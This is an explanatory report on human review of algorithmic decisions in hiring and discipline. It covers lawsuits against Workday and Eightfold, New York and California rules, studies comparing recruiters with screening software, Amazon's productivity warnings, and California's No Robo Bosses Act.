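Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every application failed. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

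Under his theory, Workday doesn't need to ask anyone's race or age. Software could infer both from his CV, which names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and gives 1995 as his graduation year. Some employers also set personality tests, and he argues that people with depression are likely to do worse on them. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing workforces and may reproduce their biases. Workday disputes this and says its tools look only at qualifications.

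The best-known evidence in the case is the timing of one rejection. Mobley applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Judge Rita Lin accepted that rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that software had made the decisions. But the timing doesn't show which part of the software made them. A screening question written by Unum would reject an applicant just as fast as a biased match score, and Workday's responsibility would be very different in the two cases.

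#### Can a software supplier be liable?

American laws against job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Mobley hadn't alleged enough facts to show that Workday was an employment agency. He tried again, arguing among other things that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

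That argument succeeded in July 2024. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers hand over one of their traditional functions to it. Rejecting applicants is such a function, whether the agent uses staff or software to do it.

Lin distinguished Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the choice. Workday's tools allegedly take part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical supplier that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know about the screening, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and unless agents could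 be liable, it appeared that nobody would be.

The ruling also narrowed the case. Lin rejected the employment-agency theory for good because Workday doesn't find candidates for employers. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. The main surviving claim was disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Workday's tools discriminate.

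#### The recruiter as a defence

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday had objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, apparently because its AI can't reject an applicant without some participation by the employer. Lin replied that the claim covered any part Workday took in the decision, not just automatic rejection. A "low" grade that reached the employer could count as taking part.

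The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore didn't treat a recruiter's involvement as defeating the claim. It also treated having to compete on unequal terms as the injury, so an applicant can seek a change in Workday's practices without proving that they would have got the job. In the earlier example, a 50-year-old ranked 600th could join the lawsuit even though no software rejected anyone, provided that the ranking came from Workday's AI and not just from criteria the employer had chosen.

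Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. That figure covers every rejection on the platform, including those by employers that had switched the AI features off. News reports often treat it as a count of rejections by the AI.

HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that in 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees. In June she allowed claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software treats signs of illness as a reason for rejection. According to HR Dive, the plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, links her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday,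 Inc* records that in July Workday failed to get permission to appeal immediately on the age law.

#### Where the case stands

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the group bringing age discrimination claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

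Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. This argument has some force for applications that recruiters opened, but much less for those they never opened, because the only human decision about those was to stop reading before reaching them.

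Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. If so, the features can't have caused most of those rejections. But the comparison doesn't show that the features had no effect, because most applications fail at every employer. If older applicants got interviews for 8% of applications with the features off and 4% with them on, the features would have halved their chances, but most applications in both groups would still have ended in rejection or silence.

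The court would need the rates by age, but Workday points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages. The plaintiffs also can't get Workday's own bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that, under a May 2026 ruling, legal privilege protects those data because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results.

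### Kistler v. Eightfold

A second lawsuit concerns applicants' access to their scores. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik applied for jobs through Eightfold's platform in 2025 and never got an interview. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold in California, alleging that it collects data about applicants from online sources, including social media, and sells employers "hidden" reports (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). The software also allegedly labels people "team player" or "introvert" before any human looks at their applications (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

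The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for governing credit files. If it is, an employer has to give applicants a copy before rejecting them because of it, and Eightfold has to investigate facts that applicants dispute. In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

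Much may depend on where the data come from. Eightfold resembles an ordinary software supplier if it only processes the CV an applicant sent to the employer, but it looks more like a credit agency if it adds material from elsewhere and sells the result. As in the SCHUFA case, one company makes the score and another sends the refusal.

A win for the plaintiffs would help applicants whose reports contain factual errors, such as a job the parser missed. It would help less for applicants whose low scores are based on correct facts, because the Act gives people a right to dispute inaccurate information but not to have a recruiter read their application.

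### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, regulates hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An employer that uses one has to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how often it gives them an above-median score. It doesn't cover age or disability. The law doesn't require anyone to read an application, and it lets an employer keep using a tool that does badly in the audit.

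The city's rules interpret "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

- It relies on the score alone.
- It gives the score more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

An employer can therefore argue that the law doesn't apply because a recruiter gives the score no more weight than the applicant's experience or covering letter. Outsiders can't check this, whereas Colorado's presumption puts the burden on the employer.

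The argument is weak for a ranked list, however. The law covers screening as well as final hiring decisions. If a recruiter reads only the 50 top-ranked files out of 1,000, the employer has relied on the score alone to reject the other 950 applicants.

For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* doesn't conclude that the other employers broke the law, since an employer that believes the law doesn't cover it has nothing to publish. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected each group more than 80% as often as the most-selected group. The tools may generally select groups at such similar rates, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

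A good audit result can also hide problems at individual employers, because employers that use the same tool can share an audit. For example, if the tool advances 60 of 100 Black applicants and 90 of 100 white applicants at a bank, but 90 and 60 at a factory, it advances 150 of 200 in each group overall. The combined ratio of Black to white selection rates is then 1, although the bank's own ratio is 0.67. Stanford researchers cited by Sellers found that a tool can pass an audit in aggregate and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

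PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports Stanford research on more than four million applications to 150 employers. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates, or about 1% of all applications studied, would have advanced if the hiring tool had recommended all racial groups at equal rates. The estimate covers the tool's recommendations, not recruiters' final choices.

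The city has done little to test employers' claims that they are outside the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The state's auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department handled complaints inconsistently and started few checks on its own initiative. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations.

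### California's civil rights rules

Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules for employment have covered any computational process that makes a decision or helps a person make one. Employers therefore can't avoid the rules by saying a recruiter was involved, as they can in New York. The rules apply existing discrimination law to these tools and are separate from the privacy regulations, which exempt decisions with enough human involvement.

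The rules also cover simple screening questions. Software that rejects or ranks people by when they can work may discriminate against those whose religion or disability limits their hours. The employer then has to show that the job requires those hours, and the form has to let applicants ask for an accommodation. A factory that automatically rejects everyone who can't work Saturdays could break the rules, even though its software makes no predictions. Asking for an accommodation is also one of the few ways an applicant can get a person involved at this stage.

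Employers have to keep the data from these tools for four years. The rules don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether the employer tested and what it did about the results. Employers therefore have a reason to produce good results and may try to keep bad ones privileged. Workday tried to keep its testing data privileged in federal court.

Enforcement depends largely on complaints. An applicant can complain to the state's Civil Rights Department, which can investigate, seek a settlement or sue, or can ask the department for permission to go to court directly. But the applicant first has to suspect that software played a part, and a standard rejection email gives little reason to. Connecticut has addressed that problem with a law that took effect in October 2026. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that companies there have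 to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. Rejected applicants still can't learn from that notice whether anyone opened their application.

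## What happens when recruiters and managers overrule the score

A recruiter who opens an application can overrule the score by interviewing someone the software ranked low or passing over someone it ranked high. Loan officers who overruled a model sometimes improved on it when they had information it lacked. By contrast, in hiring studies that allowed a comparison, recruiters who departed from a test or model mostly chose worse hires, or no better ones. But most of this evidence comes from call centres, software companies and consulting, and some of the measures of a good hire favour the software.

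### Exceptions to a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studies 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers can't name the job, but they compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work. The firms struggled to keep workers. The median worker left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training.

The firms bought an online test that asked about computer skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work. An algorithm rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged their human-resources managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

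Sites introduced the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it, allowing for differences between sites and periods. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Managers still made the decisions, so this gain came from giving them the test, not from replacing them with it.

A manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one does. Suppose six green, three yellow and one red applicant compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Five greens go unhired, so the yellow hire counts as five exceptions. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the maximum possible. Here the maximum is 14, from hiring the red applicant and a yellow one, so the rate is 5/14, or 36%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

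Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires, whereas they should have ended up with better ones if they made exceptions only when they knew something useful. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average made hires who stayed about 6% less time. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more often. It lengthened tenure by about a quarter at sites with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at sites one standard deviation above average.

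The test left managers plenty of room to improve on it. Among people who were hired and later left, those rated green stayed 122 days on average and those rated yellow stayed 110. If workers are equally likely to quit on any given day, these averages imply that a yellow hire would outlast a green one about 47% of the time. A manager with even modest insight into who would stay could therefore have found many good yellow applicants. The results suggest that bias or misplaced confidence outweighed whatever insight the managers had.

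### Did managers have good reasons?

The firms' records don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager didn't choose to overrule the score. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely, and the result held.

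They also looked at applicants whom managers had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was clearer when managers had hired reds first. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than those reds, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. The comparison may be a little unfair to the managers, since the applicants they hired later were probably the best of those they had passed over.

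Managers who made more exceptions also didn't hire faster workers, so they don't appear to have accepted shorter tenure in return for speed. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, such as calls handled or tests marked, for about 62,000 workers. The estimated effect on output is slightly negative, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1% in output per hour for each standard deviation in the exception rate. However, the output data mostly cover people who finished training, so they provide little information about anyone who left before then.

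These findings don't show that a firm should ban exceptions. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with those who made fewer, and some managers may have had information worth using. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that taking the decision away from managers could demoralise them.

### From call centres to factories and banks

These results probably apply well to a bank's own call centre or data-entry department. They are harder to apply to a factory, partly because tenure matters less when people stay for years. Suppose training takes a month, and an employer can hire either careful workers, who handle 8 cases an hour and stay four months including training, or quick workers, who handle 10 and stay two. Over a year, a position filled by careful workers gives nine productive months and one filled by quick workers gives six, so the careful workers get more done (9 × 8 = 72,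 against 6 × 10 = 60). If both groups stayed ten times as long, training would take up little of their time and the quick workers would get more done. A manager who made exceptions to hire quick workers would therefore be right to do so only in the second workplace.

The workers in the study also did a single task alone, while an assembler who falls behind can hold up the whole line. The managers who hired them generally didn't supervise them afterwards. A production supervisor who interviews a technician knows the machines and the crew, and finds out within weeks whether the choice was good. Hoffman and colleagues expect private judgement to be worth more in skilled and complex jobs, and cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals recognised quality that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

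### Software against people who read CVs

Two studies of skilled office jobs found that software did better than people at choosing whom to interview. In both, the people saw little beyond the CV, so they had few chances to learn anything that wasn't in the software's data.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm to predict which applicants would pass its interviews. In randomly chosen cases, the algorithm overrode the experienced staff who normally decided whom to interview. The interviewers didn't know how an applicant had been selected.

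Applicants selected only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those selected by both the algorithm and the staff. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive once hired. Many lacked a referral or previous experience, or had a degree from a less prestigious college. The algorithm did better partly because it found people with stronger soft skills, such as leadership, which recruiters might have expected to judge better than a machine.

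Cowgill also tested whether combining the staff's judgements with the algorithm's would beat the algorithm alone. The best combination gave almost all the weight to the algorithm, and the staff did not outperform it for any group of applicants. When staff could see the algorithm's verdict, they deferred to it. Under those conditions, having a person confirm each decision would take time and change very little.

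Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used records from a Fortune 500 company hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science. According to MIT Sloan, the data covered nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months, and the company rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs. The company hired 10% of the people its recruiters chose to interview. Li and colleagues estimate that a standard algorithm, trained to predict who would get and accept an offer, would have raised this to 32%.

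Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers had to estimate how rejected applicants would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar CVs. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something missing from the data, but another test suggests they hadn't. The company randomly assigned applications to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had been spotting talent that the data missed, the applicants they chose should have done better at interview than those chosen by more lenient recruiters, but they did not.

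### Better information for the person who decides

If recruiters add little because a CV contains little, better information might make them more useful. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,108 applicants for junior technical jobs who first completed an interview run by AI. Some recruiters then saw the CV, a score for how well it matched the job, and a report on the interview, while others saw only the CV and the score. A hiring manager who didn't know which group an applicant came from held the final interview.

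Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. Recruiters who had the report went against the CV score because they had better evidence, choosing people with lower CV scores but stronger skills in the AI interview. In a related trial with 34,493 applicants, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview listed a required skill on their CV but showed no proficiency in it.

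The shortlists were small, and the true gain in the first experiment could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points. About three in four applicants never completed the AI interview, so getting better information for the employer placed a considerable burden on applicants. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which makes the tool.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with a recruitment company in the Philippines that hires customer-service staff for American and European clients, including some in finance. The researchers randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. A recruiter made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test of language and reasoning.

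| Share of all applicants who | Recruiter interviewed | AI interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| Started the job | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.6% | 5.4% |

For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 100 more offers and about 100 more people starting work. Normally only about two-thirds of this company's offers lead to someone starting, so the recruiters seem to have made better choices as well as more offers. The latest version, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive. Most of the company's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be lower quality.

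The AI made no recommendation in this experiment, so recruiters had nothing to overrule. But when the AI conducted the interview, they gave less weight to the interview and more to the language test than when they interviewed the applicant themselves. That might be algorithm aversion or reasonable caution about a conversation they hadn't taken part in.

The AI itself may not have caused the whole improvement. When a recruiter conducted the interview, the same recruiter made the decision, whereas the AI's interviews went to someone who had never spoken to the applicant. Separating the interviewer from the decision-maker might help even if both are people. Recruiters also ended more interviews early, for example because an applicant lived too far away, while the AI covered more of the planned topics. A drawback is that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according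 to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

The experiment involved one recruitment company, one country and one type of job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, treats these as limits on how far the findings generalise. Jabarian thinks the current technology best suits high-volume, structured jobs, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the recruitment company after the study ended.

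Recruiters may also judge interviews less well than software does from the same recordings. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs, then looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their scores for later answers stayed close to their score for the first.

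But most of the largest American companies use the same AI tool. If some of the employers that later hired these applicants had used it too, its scores would predict who found work even if they measured ability badly, an advantage the recruiters' scores did not have.

### Fairness at a Danish job site

Recruiters can also be useful if they make hiring fairer, even without making it more accurate. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first given them a list of 100 recommended people, which they can use or skip. The CVs in the search results show no names, photos or genders.

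The study covers 58,765 vacancies and compares women and men in the database by the ratio of their chances of being contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio below 1 means women were less likely to be contacted than men.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
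| Recruiters who looked at the list, then searched | 0.85 |

The software-only figure is hypothetical, because the site never contacted people without a recruiter. When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for the people they picked from it and 0.88 for those they found afterwards by searching. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters correct some of the software's bias and that recruiters and software together are fairest. They suggest that the software may have learned its bias from data collected when recruiters could still see names and photos.

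The difference between recruiters and software is fairly convincing, because a recruiter working from the list improved on it. The claim that the combination beats recruiters alone is weaker, because recruiters chose when to skip the list, partly according to the industry. If they skipped it more often for electricians' jobs, where four in five CVs belong to men, the ratio for skipped lists would be lower even if they treated women and men identically. The ratios also count every available CV in the database, including those of people not qualified for the job.

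Results within occupations partly avoid this problem, and they are worse for women in manufacturing trades. Among people with CVs in the "iron and metal" category, women were about half as likely as men to be contacted (a ratio of 0.49). In "mechanics and auto", the ratio was 0.62. These figures still don't adjust for qualifications. They also reflect the recruiters' final choices, and there are no matching figures for the software alone, so it is unclear whether recruiters narrowed or widened the gap in these trades.

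In the interviews that Avery and colleagues studied, the pattern was reversed. The AI scored women higher than the recruiters did, and the share of women on a shortlist based on its scores would have been over 10 percentage points higher. Whether recruiters make hiring fairer to women therefore depends on the software and the recruiters, so an employer can only find out by checking its own.

### What counts as a good hire

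The studies disagree about recruiters partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Measure of success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Staying longer; output per hour at some firms | Teamwork and quality of work |
| Cowgill | Passing a blind interview, accepting the offer, productivity | Applicants whom neither staff nor software chose |
| Li and colleagues | Getting and accepting an offer | Performance at work, except for a small group |
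| Aka and colleagues | Passing a blind final interview | Performance at work |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Offer, start, one month in the job | Whether people stay longer than that |
| Avery and colleagues | Having a job, and its seniority, a year later | Performance at the employer that was hiring |
| Kaya and Bogers | Equal chances of contact for women and men | Who was suitable and who was hired |

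Software has an advantage when researchers judge it by the outcome its developers trained it to predict. The supplier of the test in *Discretion in Hiring* promoted it as a way to reduce turnover, and tenure was the main measure of the managers' choices. A manager who made a sensible choice for other reasons would look bad on that measure. Cowgill's algorithm learned to predict interviews, but the people it chose were also more productive, which is harder to attribute to this advantage.

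When the measure is an interview or an offer, the software is tested on how well it predicts other people's judgement. Studies by Cowgill and by Li and colleagues show that software predicts interviewers' decisions from CVs better than recruiters do. That supports moving staff time from CVs to interviews, but not removing people from hiring. If the interviewers are biased, software that predicts their decisions well will still score well. Li and colleagues could compare scores with job performance only for a small group of people who were hired, among whom higher scores tended to go with better performance ratings and more promotions.

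### When discretion is worth having

Managers, like loan officers, have the best case for overruling software when they have information it lacks. A supervisor may know that a closed plant nearby used the same unusual press, so its former operators need almost no training. A branch manager may know that half of the branch's customers speak Polish. Employers can give the software some of this information by rewriting the job description, but only if somebody thinks of it before the applications arrive. Otherwise the manager has to overrule the ranking, ideally recording the reason so the employer can check it later.

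A manager who knows the trade also has a good chance of improving on the score for new and rare jobs, though none of these studies tests this directly. The test in *Discretion in Hiring* drew on results from several firms with thousands of workers doing one task. A factory that hires six toolmakers a year would need more than 16 years to collect 100 records, and its machines would have changed by then. A supplier can pool data from many factories, but they may use the same job title for different work. The score for such jobs may therefore be little more than a comparison of words in the CV and the advertisement.

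Software can also score applicants inaccurately when its data includes few people like them. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, 9.4% of the applicants recruiters chose to interview were Black or Hispanic. The standard algorithm would have cut this to 4.2%, because it favoured groups with a proven record at the company. A recruiter who overruled it in favour of unfamiliar applicants would have given more of them interviews.

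However, the researchers found a way to do this without relying on the recruiter, by building an exploring algorithm that gives extra credit to applicants whose chances are more uncertain. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 20% chance of being hired. One attended a college that has sent the company hundreds of applicants, so the true figure is probably between 17% and 23%. The other's college has sent five, so it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The standard algorithm treats the two as equal, while the exploring algorithm picks the second, because that applicant might be excellent and the company will learn something either way.

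Of the people this algorithm would have chosen to interview, an estimated 27% would have been hired and 24.3% would have been Black or Hispanic. That hiring rate is slightly below the standard algorithm's 32% but far above the recruiters' 10%, and the interviewees would have been more diverse than those chosen by either. These figures are estimates from past applications because the company never used the algorithm to choose anyone. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that exploring also helped the algorithm detect changes in a group's chances of being hired.

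Recruiters have been doing some of this exploring by accident. Cowgill argues that the algorithm for screening software engineers could improve on the staff's choices only because the staff had been inconsistent. They usually rejected people from less prestigious colleges but sometimes interviewed one, and those interviews gave the algorithm evidence that such people did well. If software chooses every interview, or recruiters always defer to it, the employer stops collecting that evidence. An employer could keep collecting it by reserving a few interview places for applicants drawn at random, much as a bank can by lending to a few people below its cut-off.

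## Review before discipline and dismissal

Review should be easier before discipline or dismissal than in lending or hiring, because the employer can ask the worker what happened, while a recruiter has to judge a stranger from a CV. Whether review happens depends largely on when the supervisor hears about a problem and whether they can stop what the software does next.

### How a measurement becomes a warning

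Monitoring software flags employees who fall short of a target, but almost any flag can have an innocent explanation that the record lacks.

| Measure | What might trigger a flag | What the record might leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | An assembler finishes 15% fewer units than the target | A worn tool was slowing the machine |
| Errors | Inspectors reject 4% of a machinist's parts | The steel came from a bad batch |
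| Idle time | A clerk's computer registers no activity for 30 minutes | The clerk was training a new colleague |
| Sales | A bank adviser sells half as many loans as last quarter | A rival opened a branch across the road |
| Calls | An agent's calls average nine minutes instead of six | Many callers had just lost money to fraud |

The software might only put the flag on a supervisor's dashboard, or it might draft a warning and send it unless the supervisor cancels it. In the second case, a supervisor who is too busy to look effectively approves the warning.

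Warnings also add up. Suppose a factory holds a dismissal hearing after three warnings in a year. A worker whose average pace is above the target still falls below it by chance in 5% of weeks, and gets a warning each time. If the weeks are independent, this worker has a 46% chance of at least three warnings in 50 weeks. If a supervisor looks into each warning when it is issued and cancels half of them, the chance falls to 13%.

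A manager who first reviews the case at the hearing is less able to judge it. Three warnings look like a pattern, and by then nobody may remember which week a conveyor broke down. The early warnings had little effect on the employee at the time, but they are the easiest to check.

### Amazon's warehouses

The best-documented case comes from warehouses, not from factories or banks. In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that investigates unfair labour practices, about a worker who had complained about his dismissal. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) quotes the letter, which said that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". According to CBS News, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers,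 about 10% of the workforce, for inefficiency at its Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year.

Supervisors had a larger role than that quotation suggests. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that, according to the same letter, managers asked workers every day about unexplained absences from their workstations. They could stop the warning if the answer satisfied them. After several warnings, however, the system automatically fired the worker.

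Amazon denied this last part, saying that no automatic system dismisses employees, that the lawyer's statements about the system's power were wrong, and that it was correcting the record with the Board. It also told Lecher that supervisors could override the process.

The letter and the reply therefore agree that supervisors could stop at least some warnings, but disagree about who made the final decision. Neither gives the number of warnings that supervisors stopped, which would help show whether their review was more than nominal.

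*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in June 2021 Amazon began averaging workers' time away from their tasks over a longer period. Averaging can prevent many unfair warnings that someone would otherwise have to review. In the factory example, if the worker's weekly pace follows a bell curve, averaging it over four weeks would cut the chance of an unlucky result from 5% to about 0.05%. But averaging doesn't help an employee who is slowed for months by a slow machine or an illness.

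### What surveys show about banks and factories

Nothing comparable to the Amazon letter has become public about a bank or manufacturer, but their staff are monitored too. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) found that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees in the EU. Software that monitors staff or assigns their tasks and hours was most common in finance and real estate, communications, and transport. Plant and machine operators were among the workers most exposed to it.

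Firms use software to punish workers less often than to monitor them. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on the OECD's 2024 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. On average, 14% of firms had tools to sanction poor performance and 23% had tools to reward good performance. US firms probably account for much of this use, because 90% of them had tools for evaluating workers, compared with an average of 35% in the European countries and 11% in Japan.

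American firms are also far more likely than European firms to monitor staff conversations with customers and colleagues, which matters for bank call centres. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a trade union response to the survey, reports that 55% of firms in the United States monitor conversations, compared with 6% in the European countries.

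The OECD's summary doesn't give the share of managers who can overrule these tools or break its results down by industry. The closest evidence is that 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy, which suggests they didn't feel bound by the software. But 28% of the managers using the tools saw unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a problem, and 27% had trouble following the software's logic. A supervisor who doesn't know why the software flagged someone can't easily tell whether the employee's explanation answers the complaint. These figures cover every kind of management software, including programs that only schedule shifts.

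*Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) describes a larger European survey, of about 70,000 workers, that comes closer to measuring human review. The survey asked whether automatic systems carried out management tasks, including setting rosters and the speed of work, with "little or no human input". It did not ask about issuing warnings or dismissing people, so it is still unknown how often supervisors stop a warning at banks, factories or Amazon.

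### California's SB 947

California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) makes some human review compulsory. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, described it as the first such law in the country.

The Act, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, bans employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", they have further duties:

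- A person has to corroborate the decision.
- If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.
- When the employer announces the decision, it has to tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result.
- The notice has to name someone the employee can contact, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

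The definition of an automated decision system covers statistics and data analytics as well as AI, as long as the system produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that materially affects people. A database of units per hour doesn't count, but a program that turns those figures into a list of people to warn probably does.

The Act doesn't define "primarily". An employer could claim that it relied mainly on a supervisor's opinion and that the flag only prompted the supervisor to look. But once the authorities show that the employer used such a system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This resembles Colorado's presumption and exists for the same reason, which is that the employer has the records.

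Manufacturers are exempt where they need the software to comply with federal law or a federal contract on developing aircraft or products for defence and space. A union can waive the Act in a collective agreement, but the waiver must be explicit and the agreement must protect workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

The penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review costs $120 in staff time and the state catches one violation in ten. The expected fine for skipping the review is $50, so an employer that thinks only about the fine will skip it. The employer's financial risk is somewhat higher, because one dismissal can involve several violations and the authorities can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court.

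Employees can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, but they can't sue under the Act themselves. The bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed the right to sue. They also gave employees the right to a description instead of a copy of the past 12 months of data, and allowed the Commissioner to enforce the Act rather than requiring it.

### Checking the software with its own data

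SmarterArticles objects that the Act lets a reviewer check "a machine's homework using the machine's own numbers". The text supports this reading, because the reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The Act lists managers' evaluations, work product and witness interviews as examples of other information, but the "or" makes all of it optional.

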